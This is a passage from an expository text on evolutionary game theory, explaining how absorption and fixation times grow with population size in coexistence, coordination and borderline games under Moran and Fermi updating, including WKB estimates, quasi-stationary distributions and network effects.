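Many authors treat the share of cooperators as a continuous, diffusing variable, which gives differential equations that are easier to solve. Doering and colleagues show that this approximation generally gives the wrong barrier, because it replaces ln(T⁺/T⁻) with 2(T⁺ − T⁻)/(T⁺ + T⁻). The two are nearly equal when selection is weak, but the exponent multiplies any difference between them by N. In a model of an epidemic far above the persistence threshold, with 1,000 people, the diffusion estimate of the time to extinction was too short by a factor of about ten million.

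The error is much smaller in the running examples. In Example 1, the shortcut gives a barrier of 0.1237 instead of 0.125, which makes the estimated time for 1,000 players too short by a factor of about 3.6. That may be tolerable, but the error grows with N.

The exact calculation requires that there be only two strategies. All compositions then lie on one line, and a population must pass through every composition in between to reach an edge. With three or more strategies, a population can leave an equilibrium in many directions, and the most likely path out determines the barrier. Sandholm and Staudigl (2015), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, prove how fast the probability of such excursions falls as N grows. Their theorem requires that individuals choose every strategy with positive probability at all times, so it does not cover pure imitation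 without mutation.

### How the time grows in other games

Exponential growth is specific to coexistence games. Antal and Scheuring worked out how the conditional fixation time of a single mutant grows in every kind of two-strategy game:

| Kind of game | Payoffs | Growth of the time, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy is always better | a > c and b > d, or a < c and b < d | N ln N |
| Coordination: each strategy is the best reply to itself | a > c and b < d | N ln N |
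| Coexistence | a < c and b > d | √N e^(N × the smaller barrier) |
| No selection | a = c and b = d | N² |
| Borderline | only one of a = c and b = d holds | N^(3/2) |

If one strategy is always better, its players increase by a roughly constant percentage per generation while they are rare, and the other strategy's players later decline in the same way. Growing from one player to a sizeable share of N takes a number of generations proportional to ln N, and eliminating the remaining opponents takes about as long. Since a generation is N steps, the total is of order N ln N steps. Almost all of this time passes while one strategy is rare, when the composition seldom changes. In large populations, selection makes fixation faster in this case than drift alone would.

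The borderline cases combine both kinds of motion. If a = c and b > d, cooperators have an advantage while they are rare, but it vanishes as they approach fixation. When m defectors remain, the payoff difference is of order m/N, and its accumulated effect from there to fixation is of order m²/N, which is negligible if m is much smaller than √N. The last √N or so compositions are therefore effectively neutral. A successful mutant's descendants spend about N steps at each of them, as they do at every composition without selection, for a total of about N^(3/2) steps.

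The other borderline, b = d, occurs in the snowdrift game when the benefit equals the cost, and there the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Cremer and colleagues start their populations with equal numbers of both strategies, so the absorption time grows as N^(3/2) only on the two borderlines of the coexistence games. On the borderlines of the coordination games, selection moves an evenly split population away from the neutral edge, and only a mutant that starts at that edge has to pass through the slow region.

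At any finite population size, one growth law changes gradually into the other. As c approaches a, the barrier towards all-cooperate shrinks with the square of c − a, and exponential growth becomes visible only once N times the barrier is well above 1. Antal and Scheuring illustrated this by raising a from 1 towards 3 with b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1. At a = 1, exponential growth was clear. With a closer to 3, it appeared only in larger populations, and fixation in small ones could even be faster than without selection, although the game was still a coexistence game.

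### Why coordination games are fast

A coordination game also has an interior composition at which both strategies earn the same, given by the same formula for x*. But selection pushes the population away from this point, so the landscape is inverted, with a hill at x* and a low point at each edge. A population near x* may stay there for a while, but once drift moves it to one side, selection carries it down to the edge.

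In the formula for s_n, the products q_n are now largest near x*, so 1/q_n is exponentially small there. But L_n and R_n also get most of their value from the products near x*, which makes them exponentially large by the same factor, and the two exponentials cancel. The population therefore spends order √N steps at each of about √N compositions near x*, or order N steps in total, which is less than the N ln N steps it spends near the edges.

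A hill exponentially reduces the chance that a mutant takes over. Swapping the two rows of Example 1's payoff table produces a coordination game in which cooperators earn 1.5 against each other and nothing against defectors, while defectors earn 1 against cooperators and 0.5 against each other. In a population of 100, a lone cooperator has about a one in ten million chance of taking over. If it succeeds, it needs only about 5,000 steps, compared with 19,800 without selection and tens of millions in Example 1. Successful climbs are quick because they are descents of the same slope in reverse, and selection makes those descents fast. If the mutants lingered on the way up, selection would almost certainly drive them back to extinction.

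## The long mixed phase before absorption

In a coexistence game, the population soon gets close to the coexistence equilibrium x*, stays near it for nearly the whole time before absorption, and then loses one of its strategies quite suddenly. An absorption time of tens of millions of steps is therefore mostly a wait for one rare event, as in radioactive decay, rather than a slow drift towards an edge.

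### Settling, waiting and collapse

In Example 1 with 100 players, a small displacement from x* shrinks by a factor of e every 8 generations, or 800 steps, under the average motion of the Fermi process. If cooperation starts with one player and doesn't die out first, it takes about 3,000 steps on average to spread to 49 players, where payoffs are equal. The population then fluctuates around this composition, with a standard deviation of about 10 players, for an average of 59 million steps. If cooperators eventually die out, their final decline from 49 to none also takes about 3,000 steps on average. The two averages agree because every final decline, run backwards, is a successful rise of a lone cooperator. An observer who checked the population every 10,000 steps would probably see an ordinary mixture at one check and a uniform population at the next.

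Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2012), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, studied fluctuations in a hawk-dove game with the same payoff difference as Example 1, under an updating rule that makes selection about twice as strong. Near x*, selection pulls the population back in proportion to its displacement, while random changes in the population shares, with variance proportional to 1/N, push it around. Together they produce a standard deviation of √(N/2) players, or about 7 players when N = 100. In simulations started at x*, the time until the population first strayed a given distance from x* and the time to fixation both grew exponentially with N.

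The same pattern appears in other kinds of models. *Extinction scenarios in evolutionary processes* (2019) gives conditions under which a Wright-Fisher population, which replaces all its members at once, spends almost all the time before the first extinction near the equilibrium. In *Extinction dynamics from meta-stable coexistences in an evolutionary game* (2017), the total number of players also varies. The probability distribution over compositions still converges quickly to one that peaks at the coexistence point, which then decays on a single, much longer time scale.

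### The quasi-stationary distribution

Let π_1, …, π_{N−1} be probabilities of the mixed compositions, summing to 1. They form a quasi-stationary distribution if a population whose composition has this distribution now will have it again after the next step, given that it is still mixed. Unlike an ordinary stationary distribution, which describes a population that can continue forever, a quasi-stationary distribution describes the populations that are still mixed, although all will eventually be absorbed.

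*Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems* (2011) cites a 1965 theorem that a finite chain has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution if it meets two conditions. The chain must be able to get from any mixed state to any other without being absorbed, and it must not be periodic, as it would be if it alternated between even and odd states. The Moran and Fermi processes meet both conditions because the number of cooperators can rise, fall or stay the same in any mixed state.

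*Sharp asymptotics for the quasi-stationary distribution of birth-and-death processes* (2014) writes the quasi-stationary distribution of a birth-death chain with a single absorbing state as a product of two factors. The first is the weight that makes each move and its reverse equally frequent, which is 1/(q_n T⁺(n)) in the notation used here. The second reflects the chance of surviving from composition n. In a large coexistence game with two absorbing states, this second factor is nearly constant except close to the edges, where many populations are about to be absorbed. Most of the distribution is therefore the bell curve around x* that dominates the absorption time.

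A quasi-stationary distribution exists even if almost no population stays mixed long enough to settle into it. In Example 1 with four players, absorption from an even split takes about 22 steps, but a displacement needs 8 generations (32 steps) to shrink by a factor of e, so there is effectively no mixed phase. Chalub and Souza warn about this in their 2025 paper on finite and infinite models, and suspect that settling is fast enough, compared with absorption, only in games with x* = 1/2. That seems too pessimistic for a fixed selection intensity. In Example 2, where x* = 2/3, displacements in a population of 100 shrink by a factor of e every 600 steps, and absorption takes about three million steps.

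### Why the waiting time is close to exponential

Suppose the composition follows the quasi-stationary distribution. The population can reach an edge in the next step only from one cooperator or from N − 1, so the probability of absorption in that step is

p = T⁻(1)π_1 + T⁺(N−1)π_{N−1}.

If the population is still mixed after a step, its composition has the same distribution as before, so the probability of absorption in the next step is again p. The probability of still being mixed after t steps is therefore (1 − p)^t, or about e^(−pt), and the mean time to absorption is 1/p. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (2011) proves that, in general, the extinction time from a quasi-stationary start is geometric in discrete time and exponential in continuous time. *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (2017) uses the same argument for the extinction of a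 whole population of cooperators and defectors.

A real population does not start in the quasi-stationary distribution, but a large one soon gets close to it. Ashcroft and colleagues express the time a lone mutant needs to take over as the sum of N − 1 independent exponential waits. In Example 1 with 100 players, one of these waits averages 59 million steps and the next longest about 800. The sum is therefore almost indistinguishable from a single exponential wait.

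The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so absorption times vary widely. In this example, half of all populations have become homogeneous after 41 million steps and one in twenty after only 3 million, while one in twenty is still mixed after 175 million. The expected remaining time does not depend on how long a population has already been mixed. It is 59 million steps both for a population that has been mixed for 100 million steps and for one that has only recently settled into the mixed phase.

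The starting mixture affects the mean absorption time only through the risk that a rare strategy dies out before the population reaches equilibrium. A population of 100 that starts with 10 cooperators loses them all this early in 1.5% of runs, which lowers its mean absorption time by about 1.5%. When it starts with 20 cooperators, the risk is below 0.1%.

### Where the mixture is centred

The average composition during the mixed phase is the one at which both strategies earn the same only if selection pulls equally hard toward that point from both sides. For the average to stay steady, gains and losses of cooperators have to balance over the whole distribution, so a stronger pull on one side of the equal-payoff point shifts the average to the other side.

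The average pull per step in the Fermi process is x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2). In Example 2 the equilibrium lies closer to all-cooperate, so the factor x(1 − x) makes the pull weaker above x* than at the same distance below it, and the population spends more time above x*. With 100 players, payoffs are equal at 65.7 cooperators, but the average during the mixed phase is 66.8. This average is close to the infinite-population value of 66.7 by coincidence, because excluding play against oneself lowers the point of equal payoffs by one and the uneven pull raises the average by about the same amount. In Example 1 the pull is nearly symmetric around x*, and the average of 48.9 is close to the point of equal payoffs, 49.

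In a large population the shift is roughly (2x* − 1)/(x*(1 − x*)κ) players, where κ = β(b − d + c − a). It doesn't grow with N, so the share of cooperators approaches x* as the population grows. But the shift is inversely proportional to β, so under weak selection the share in a moderately large population can still differ noticeably from x*.

### The WKB calculation

The probability of absorption per step depends on π_1 and π_{N−1}, which lie in the far tails of the distribution. Mobilia and Assaf calculate them with the Wentzel–Kramers–Brillouin (WKB) method, which approximates functions that vary exponentially fast, using 1/N as the small parameter.

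They begin by assuming that the population has settled. The probability of having n cooperators at time t is then π_n e^(−t/τ), where τ is the absorption time. Because τ is exponentially large, the π_n hardly change from step to step, and inflow and outflow at each composition must nearly cancel:

0 = T⁺(n−1)π_{n−1} + T⁻(n+1)π_{n+1} − [T⁺(n) + T⁻(n)]π_n.

The exponential ansatz is the assumption that the solution, written as a function of the share x = n/N, has the form

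π(x) = K e^(−N S(x) − S_1(x)),

with smooth functions S and S_1 and a constant K. S is the action, a term from mechanics. Moving to a neighbouring composition changes x by 1/N and therefore multiplies π by about e^(±S′(x)), where S′ is the slope of S. Inserting this into the balance equation and keeping only the largest terms gives

T⁺(x)(e^(S′) − 1) + T⁻(x)(e^(−S′) − 1) = 0.

One solution is S′ = 0, which would make the action flat. The other is S′ = ln(T⁻/T⁺). Its integral is the landscape U whose edges rise above x* by the barriers h_D and h_C, so the method reproduces the exponential growth law. What it adds is the factor in front. The terms of the next order in 1/N give S_1 = ½ ln(T⁺T⁻), and the requirement that the bell curve around x* has total probability 1 fixes K. The result is

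π(x) = T⁺(x*) √(S″(x*) / (2πN T⁺(x)T⁻(x))) e^(−N[S(x) − S(x*)]),

where S″(x*) is the curvature of the action at the equilibrium, equal to κ in the Fermi process.

This formula fails at the edges, because T⁺ and T⁻ go to zero there and the expression blows up. When cooperators are few, however, both probabilities are proportional to n, and the balance equation has the simple solution

π_n = π_1 (R^n − 1) / ((R − 1)n),

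where R is the ratio of gains to losses for a rare cooperator, e^(β(b−d)) in the Fermi process. This edge solution is valid as long as n is much smaller than √N. For n well above 1 but well below √N, both formulas hold, so they must agree, and that condition determines π_1:

π_1 = √(N S″(x*)/(2π)) × T⁺(x*)(R − 1) / √(T⁺′(0)T⁻′(0)) × e^(−N h_D).

Here T⁺′(0) and T⁻′(0) are the slopes of the two probabilities at x = 0. The same matching at the other edge gives π_{N−1}. The probability flowing into the two edges per step is T⁻(1)π_1 + T⁺(N−1)π_{N−1}, and the absorption time is its inverse. The method requires N times each barrier to be well above 1, because otherwise populations are absorbed before they settle into the mixed phase.

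Mobilia and Assaf checked the result for a Moran process with a = 0.1, b = 0.7, c = 0.6, d = 0.2 and w = 0.5. This game's equilibrium is at 1/2, and the barriers are 0.088 towards all-defect and 0.092 towards all-cooperate. They solved the equations for the probabilities numerically and found excellent agreement for both the whole quasi-stationary distribution with 150 players and the absorption time as a function of N. At 150 players the formula gives about 140 million steps. A plain bell curve with the right centre and width was visibly wrong in the tails, which determine absorption.

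### How long Example 1 takes

For Example 1 the two flows are equal, and the formula reduces to

absorption time ≈ 19.8 × √N × e^(N/8) steps.

The table compares this estimate with the exact mean from an even split, calculated from the recursion.

| Players | WKB estimate (steps) | Exact mean (steps) | Exact mean (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3 × 10⁴ | 9.0 × 10⁴ | 1,800 |
| 100 | 5.3 × 10⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁷ | 585,000 |
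| 200 | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 106 billion |

If every player reconsidered once a day on average, the mixture would last about 5 years with 50 players, 1,600 years with 100 and 290 million years with 200. The estimate is 19% too low for 50 players, 9% too low for 100 and 5% too low for 200. This is good accuracy for a method that discards corrections of relative size 1/N, and the errors are tiny compared with the factor of several hundred thousand between the last two rows.

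### What happens to a single mutant

A lone mutant's strategy either disappears early or becomes established, meaning that it spreads until the population reaches the mixed phase. While cooperators are rare in a large population, each change in their number is a gain or a loss with nearly constant odds, e^(β(b−d)) to 1. A random walk with such odds that starts one step above zero avoids ever hitting zero with probability

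1 − e^(−β(b−d)).

For Example 1 this is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39. The exact chance of reaching the point of equal payoffs is 0.37 with 100 players and 0.38 with 200. Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, derive an expression of the same form for the chance that a single mutant takes over when its strategy is always better. Once established, such a mutant almost certainly takes over, whereas in a coexistence game establishment only begins the long mixed phase before absorption.

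Mutants that fail do so quickly. In Example 1 with 100 players, a cooperator's line that dies out early lasts about 250 steps on average, but the mean absorption time over all runs that start from a single cooperator is about 22 million steps.

Assaf and Mobilia illustrated the effect of small starting groups in a Moran population of 300, with 5, 10, 20 or 30 initial mutants. Their formula for the fixation probability assumes that the population reaches the mixed phase. The exact probabilities approached the formula's values as selection became stronger, and did so at weaker selection when there were more initial mutants.

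### Which strategy wins

Once the population has settled, each strategy's chance of winning is its share of the total flow. The starting mixture no longer matters.

For the Fermi process there is a short way to the odds. A lone mutant takes over by first becoming established and then winning from the mixture, so the probability of takeover is the product of the two chances. The ratio of the two lone mutants' takeover probabilities is known exactly: it is q_{N−1} for the defector relative to the cooperator. Dividing out the chances of establishment leaves

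odds for cooperators ≈ [(1 − e^(−β(c−a))) / (1 − e^(−β(b−d)))] × 1/q_{N−1}.

In Example 2 the odds in favour of cooperation are approximately 0.62 × e^(N/4 − 1.5). The exact odds are about 35,000 to 1 with 50 players and 10 billion to 1 with 100. Defection is rarer at equilibrium and has the higher barrier to cross. The population in this game therefore stays mixed for a long time and then almost certainly reaches full cooperation.

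In Example 1, where the barriers are equal, cooperators win only 28% of the time with 100 players, and this probability approaches 1/(1 + e), or 27%, in very large populations. Assaf and Mobilia's formula gives each strategy an even chance because it lets individuals play against themselves. Excluding self-play changes the payoff difference by only about 1/N at each composition, but the changes add up over N compositions and multiply the cooperators' odds of winning by a constant, here 1/e. Assaf and Mobilia attribute the discrepancy in the prefactor to these 1/N terms and consider them unimportant for the qualitative picture. The terms change the limiting constant of the absorption time in Example 1 by less than 1%, but they affect who wins a symmetric game at any population size.

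The two strategies rarely have similar chances of taking over the population. Moving the equilibrium x* away from 1/2 changes the odds that cooperators win by a factor of about e^(Nκ(x* − 1/2)), so with 100 players and κ = 1, an equilibrium at 0.53 instead of 0.50 multiplies those odds by about 20. Chalub and Souza call this the near one-half law. When selection is weak but still dominates drift, both strategies have about an even chance if x* = 1/2, and one of them is almost certain to win if x* lies outside a small band around 1/2 that narrows as the population grows.

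With stronger selection in the Moran process, even the position of x* is a poor predictor of which strategy will win. Chalub and Souza give a game in which three quarters of the population play the first strategy at equilibrium, and that strategy is almost certain to win if the population is large enough. Subtracting ten from every payoff leaves the equilibrium at three quarters but makes the same strategy almost certain to die out, because it changes the fitness ratios and therefore the relative height of the two edges.

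### Two clocks

The "conditional" fixation times of Mobilia and Assaf are the inverse flows into the two edges, not the durations of successful takeovers. During the mixed phase, each strategy has a constant chance per step of taking over, and the first to do so ends the run. In Example 2 with 100 players, the inverse flows are about three million steps for cooperation and 3 × 10¹⁶ for defection. The second figure is how long defection would take on average if cooperation could not take over first.

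When the chance of reaching each end state is constant per step, the absorption time is independent of which state the population reaches, so the rare runs that end in defection also last about three million steps on average.

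## How selection strength and payoffs change the growth

The exponential law holds in the limit where N grows while the payoffs and selection intensity stay fixed. The behavior of a particular population depends on the exponent, which is N times the smaller barrier. If it is well above 1, the population settles near the coexistence equilibrium x* and stays there until a rare, large fluctuation eliminates one of the strategies. If it is well below 1, drift carries the population across the whole range of compositions before selection has much effect, and the absorption time is close to its value without selection.

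### N times the barrier

In the Fermi process the barriers are proportional to β, so reducing β has the same effect on the exponent as reducing N. The table shows this for Example 1 with 100 players, starting from an even split.

| β | N × barrier | Absorption time (steps) | Relative to no selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13,800 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 14,300 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 21,000 | 1.5 |
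| 1 | 12.5 | 59 million | 4,300 |

At β = 0.01, every ten players add only 0.0125 to the exponent, and selection prolongs the mixture by about 4%. There is no mixed phase in this case, because the bell curve around x* would have a standard deviation of √(N/κ) = 100 players, the size of the whole population.

The same β is strong enough in a larger population. With 10,000 players and β = 0.01, the exponent is again 12.5, and absorption takes about 4,200 times as long as it would without selection. The term "weak selection" is therefore ambiguous. Mobilia and Assaf point out that a small w covers a much wider range of cases than a small Nw, and most analytical results for weak selection assume a small Nw. Their formula for the absorption time applies to small w only if w is much larger than 1/N.

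### A first-order formula for weak selection

For very weak selection, Altrock and Traulsen expanded the exact fixation times in powers of β and kept the first-order term. For a single cooperator in the Fermi process, the conditional fixation time is

t_fix ≈ 2N(N − 1) × [1 + β(b − d + c − a)(N² + N − 6) / (36(N − 1))],

and the absorption time, which counts all runs, is

t_1 ≈ 2NH × [1 + (βv/2)((N − 1)/H − 1)],

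where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) and v = [N(b − d) − (a − d)]/(N − 1). In a large population v is close to b − d, the advantage of a rare cooperator.

Under such weak selection, nearly all single mutants die out, most of them early, so the average absorption time over all runs depends on how well cooperators do while they are rare. It hardly depends on a and c, the payoffs that cooperators and defectors earn against cooperators. A successful mutant's strategy passes through every composition of the population, and the time this takes depends only on how steeply the payoff difference falls as cooperators become more common.

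In a coexistence game, b − d and c − a are both positive, so weak selection always lengthens the conditional time when there are more than two players. It also lengthens the absorption time, except in very small populations where v can be negative. For Example 1 with 100 players and β = 0.01, the formulas give increases of 2.8% for the conditional time and 4.5% for the absorption time.

The conditional time increases by 4.2% for Example 2, more than for Example 1. At β = 1 the order is reversed, with Example 2 taking about three million steps and Example 1 taking 59 million. When selection is weak, drift takes the population over the whole range, and selection on both sides of x* adds to the delay. Under strong selection the population leaves over the lower of its two barriers, which is lower in Example 2 than in Example 1.

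Altrock and Traulsen's numerical examples suggest that the expansion is accurate only up to a β of order 1/N. Above that, it increasingly underestimates the slowdown. For Example 1 with 100 players, it gives a 28% increase in the conditional time at β = 0.1, where the true increase is about 38%. At β = 1, it gives less than a fourfold increase, where the true increase is about 3,000-fold.

### Selection that weakens as the population grows

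Theorists often let N go to infinity while holding N times the selection intensity fixed, as population geneticists do to keep selection and drift comparable. Absorption time then no longer grows exponentially with N. If β = g/N for a constant g, the barriers shrink in proportion to 1/N, so the exponent does not depend on N (in Example 1 it is g/8).

Selection then multiplies the no-selection time by a factor that depends on g but not on N. The absorption time from a given mixture therefore grows in proportion to N² when measured in steps, or N when measured in generations, as it does under pure drift. The first-order formula has the same property, since its correction to the conditional time approaches g(b − d + c − a)/36. The factor can still be very large, and for Example 1 with g = 100 it is about 4,200.

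Between these cases, the growth depends on how fast β falls. If β = 1/√N, the exponent in Example 1 is √N/8, so the absorption time grows faster than any power of N but more slowly than an exponential. If individuals compare payoffs summed over all opponents instead of averaged, as in Traulsen and colleagues' version of the Fermi process, selection strengthens with N even when β is fixed, and the exponent grows like N².

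### How the payoffs change the exponent

Raising all payoffs by the same factor raises the Fermi barriers by that factor. Raising only the benefit of clearing the road has a less obvious effect. With the cost fixed at 1, a rare defector's advantage c − a is always 1/2, while a rare cooperator's advantage b − d is the benefit minus 1. For β = 1 the smaller barrier is

(benefit − 1)² / (2 × benefit − 1) if the benefit is between 1 and 1.5,

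1 / (8 × benefit − 4) if it is 1.5 or more.

The barrier is highest at a benefit of 1.5 (Example 1) and falls to 1/12 at a benefit of 2 (Example 2) and 1/76 at a benefit of 10. Above 1.5, a more valuable cleared road shortens the coexistence of the two strategies. It moves the equilibrium towards all-cooperate without making rare defectors any more successful, so a smaller drift eliminates them. Near a benefit of 1, the mixture is also fragile, because cooperators are few and barely better off than defectors.

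The barriers also explain why exponential growth appeared only in ever larger populations in the Moran example of Antal and Scheuring, in which a approaches 3 while b = 4, c = 3, d = 1 and w = 1:

| a | Smaller barrier | Population at which N × barrier = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 0.013 | 77 |
| 2.9 | 0.00055 | about 1,800 |

Below these sizes, selection can make fixation faster than drift alone would. With a = 2.9 and 100 players, the two strategies earn the same when about four defectors are left. When a lone cooperator's strategy takes over, it spreads quickly to this point, because cooperators earn up to four times as much as defectors while cooperators are rare. The last few defectors then have to be lost through drift, but selection opposes this only very weakly. The takeover takes less than a third of the 9,900 steps it would take without selection.

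At first, the absorption time grows roughly like N^(3/2), as in the borderline games, so it falls further below the no-selection time, which grows like N². The exponential factor dominates only when the exponent is well above 1, and it eventually makes fixation slower than under drift. For a = 2.9 this requires thousands of players, so an experiment or simulation with a few hundred would not reveal that the game has exponential absorption times.

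### Very strong selection

As the selection strength β increases, the barriers under the Fermi rule grow without limit, and so does the expected absorption time. When β is large, a rare strategy that earns more is very unlikely to be lost, because its players almost never copy someone who earns less. The Moran process with fitness e^(wπ) behaves the same way.

In both processes, infinitely strong selection makes the direction of every change certain, but the timing remains random because many steps don't change the composition. Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, constructed a rule that removes this randomness. Individuals reproduce in proportion to an exponential fitness and die in proportion to its inverse. Under infinitely strong selection, a copy of the individual with the highest payoff replaces the one with the lowest payoff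 at every step. A coordination game then ends after exactly as many steps as there were initial players of the losing strategy, unless it starts where payoffs are equal. In a coexistence game, the population moves to the equilibrium and then switches indefinitely between neighbouring compositions.

In the standard Moran process, an individual with a lower payoff usually has some chance to reproduce even at w = 1, where selection is strongest. If all the game's payoffs are positive, the absorption time is therefore finite for every w.

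Strong selection can keep even a small population mixed. In Example 1 with five players, a lone cooperator earns 0.125 more than a defector, but when there are two cooperators, each earns 0.125 less than a defector. At β = 100, the population alternates between one and two cooperators for about 2.8 million steps before the last cooperator disappears. The exponent here is 12.5, far below the 62.5 given by the large-population formula. Excluding self-play moves the point of equal payoffs from 2.5 cooperators to 1.5, and this shift has a large effect in such a small group.

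Stronger selection doesn't always lengthen the absorption time. With four players, the time from an even split rises from 18.67 steps without selection to 21.56 at β = 1, but returns to exactly 18.67 as β goes to infinity, because a lone cooperator is as likely to be lost as to be joined by a second, however large β is. Altrock and colleagues found that in some small populations with coexistence games, the conditional fixation time rises, falls, and then rises again as selection strengthens from zero.

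Strong selection also makes the winner more predictable, though the win takes longer. According to Altrock and Traulsen, as selection strengthens, the probability that the first strategy eventually takes over approaches 1 if the two payoffs are equal when more than N/2 players use that strategy, and 0 if they are equal when fewer do. In Example 1, the payoffs are equal when the number of cooperators is one below N/2. With 100 players, cooperators win 28% of the time at β = 1, but their odds fall to about 1 to 22,000 at β = 10.

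### Where the diffusion approximation fails

The diffusion (or Fokker-Planck) approximation gets the barriers slightly wrong, and whether this matters depends on the combination of N and the selection intensity w. The approximation keeps only the first term of ln(T⁺/T⁻) = 2y + (2/3)y³ + …, where y = (T⁺ − T⁻)/(T⁺ + T⁻). Since y is of order w, each composition contributes an error of order w³, which adds up to an error of order Nw³ in the exponent over N compositions.

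Many calculations simplify further by replacing 2y with a straight line through x*, a step called the linear noise approximation. In the Moran process the true curve bends by an amount of order w², so the error in the exponent grows to order Nw². Assaf and Mobilia conclude that the linearised version is reliable only if w is much smaller than N^(−1/2), and the full version only if w is much smaller than N^(−1/3). For 10,000 players these limits are 0.01 and about 0.05. Above them the estimates can be wrong by exponentially large factors, even when w is small.

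Mobilia and Assaf tested the linearised estimate of fixation probabilities in a coordination game with a = 4, b = 0.2, c = 0.3 and d = 3.8, using a Moran population of 100. At w = 0.1, where Nw² = 1, the estimate was off by about 7% for small groups of mutants. At w = 0.75, it was wrong by orders of magnitude. This comparison does not cover absorption times in coexistence games, but the argument carries over to them because the same logarithm determines the barriers in both kinds of game.

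For Example 1 in the Moran process with w = 1, the linearised approximation puts both barriers at 0.167, but the true barriers are 0.405 towards all-defect and 0.118 towards all-cooperate. With 100 players, this error makes the exponential factor in the absorption time more than 100 times too large. The approximation also fails to show that the population will almost certainly end with everyone cooperating.

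In the Fermi process, the linearised diffusion approximation gives exactly the right barriers because ln(T⁺/T⁻) is already a straight line. The full approximation, normally the better of the two, is slightly off. Assaf and Mobilia regard the linearised version's success as a coincidence without general implications, so a diffusion calculation's success for the Fermi process is no reason to trust it under another updating rule.

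## Networks, fixed-strategy players, two populations and delays

Absorption time grows exponentially with population size only if selection pushes the population back toward the coexistence equilibrium x* and random drift weakens as the population grows. Both conditions hold when any player can meet and copy any other, every player can change strategy, opponents belong to the same population, and payoffs reflect its current composition. Changing one of these assumptions can slow the exponential growth, remove it or, in one case, speed it up.

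### Hubs on scale-free networks

In a scale-free network, the share of individuals with k neighbours falls as k^(−ν). If ν is between 2 and 3, a few individuals, called hubs, have very many neighbours. Assaf and Mobilia (2012) argued in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* that absorption times of snowdrift games on such networks follow a stretched exponential, e^(constant × N^α) with α below 1.

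In this model, individuals replace only their neighbours, but fitness depends on the share ρ of cooperators in the whole network. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has fitness 1 + s(b − d)(1 − ρ) and the defector has fitness 1 + s(c − a)ρ, where s is the selection intensity. Cooperators therefore have the advantage throughout the network when ρ is below x*. The network determines who can replace whom, but selection still moves ρ towards x*.

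The 2012 paper used link dynamics. Each step picks a random link, and if it joins a cooperator and a defector, one of them reproduces and its offspring replaces the other. Sabsovich, Mobilia and Assaf (2017), in *Large Fluctuations in Anti-Coordination Games on Scale-Free Graphs*, withdrew the result for this rule. The earlier simulations had at most 4,000 individuals. With 20,000 or more, the logarithm of the absorption time grew like N to the power 1.03, 1.01 and 0.99 for ν = 2.2, 2.5 and 3, which is the ordinary exponential law. Without selection, link dynamics keeps the average share of cooperators constant when every individual counts equally, whereas the earlier theory had assumed this held when each individual counts in proportion to its number of neighbours.

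The stretched exponential does hold under the voter model, in which a random individual dies and the offspring of a random neighbour takes its place. For ν between 2 and 3, the theory gives α = 2(ν − 2)/(ν − 1), and the simulations agree:

| ν | Predicted α | Measured α |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.35 ± 0.06 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| 2.8 | 0.89 | 0.87 ± 0.19 |

Under the voter model, a hub dies no more often than anyone else, but it supplies replacements for many neighbours. The population's fate then depends heavily on a few individuals, and drift is as strong as in a well-mixed population of only

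N_eff = N × (mean number of neighbours)² / (mean squared number of neighbours).

Under link dynamics, a hub's many links make it reproduce more often but also die more often, and the two effects cancel.

With ν = 2.5, doubling the population multiplies the exponent in the absorption time by about 1.6 instead of 2. The absorption time still grows faster than any power of N. Above ν = 3, N_eff is proportional to N, so the absorption time grows exponentially with N. The theory assumes weak selection, and the simulations of absorption times used s of at most 0.01.

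### Rings, where payoffs are local

The exponential growth in absorption time can disappear if payoffs come only from neighbours. In *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2018) placed N individuals on a ring, each playing with its two neighbours, and set fitness to an exponential function of payoff. The descendants of a single mutant form one unbroken block, so the composition changes only at the block's two ends.

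A cooperator at the end of a block has one cooperator and one defector as neighbours, so its average payoff is (a + b)/2. The defector next to it averages (c + d)/2. These payoffs change only when one strategy has a single player left. Until then, a strategy gains nothing by becoming rarer, so no barrier builds up as N grows.

Under the birth-death rule, the Moran process runs with offspring replacing a random neighbour. In Example 1, the cooperator and the defector at the boundary of a block of cooperators on a ring both earn an average of 0.75 from their two neighbours, so the block is equally likely to grow or shrink. With β = 1 and a block of 50 cooperators on a ring of 100, absorption takes about 113,000 steps, compared with 125,000 without selection and tens of millions in a well-mixed population. In Example 2, the cooperator at the boundary earns 1.25 and the defector 1, so the cooperators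 advance steadily and the absorption time grows only like N².

Altrock and colleagues focused on infinitely strong selection, which makes the absorption time infinite in a well-mixed coexistence game. On a ring with the birth-death rule, a mutant in some coexistence games is certain to take over, in 2N − 3 steps on average. In these games, the mutants form a block and the ones at its ends are the fittest individuals, so one of them reproduces at every step. Half the time, its offspring replaces a resident.

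The snowdrift game with shared costs never meets the conditions for this. A cooperator at the end of its block would have to earn more from a defector than from another cooperator, but sharing the cost makes a greater than b. A defector at the end of its block would have to earn more than a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, which requires the cost to exceed the benefit. The fittest individuals are usually inside the block of cooperators, where their offspring replace only other cooperators, so the composition stops changing.

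Under the death-birth rule, a random individual dies and its two neighbours compete to fill the gap. Nothing changes until an individual at a boundary dies, so the outcome depends heavily on chance even under infinitely strong selection. In coexistence games that allow a mutant to take over, the takeover takes on the order of N² or N³ steps. The N³ case requires c + d > 2a, where the mutants play the first strategy. In that case, whenever an individual at a boundary dies, the opposite strategy fills the gap, so the length of the mutant block changes at random.

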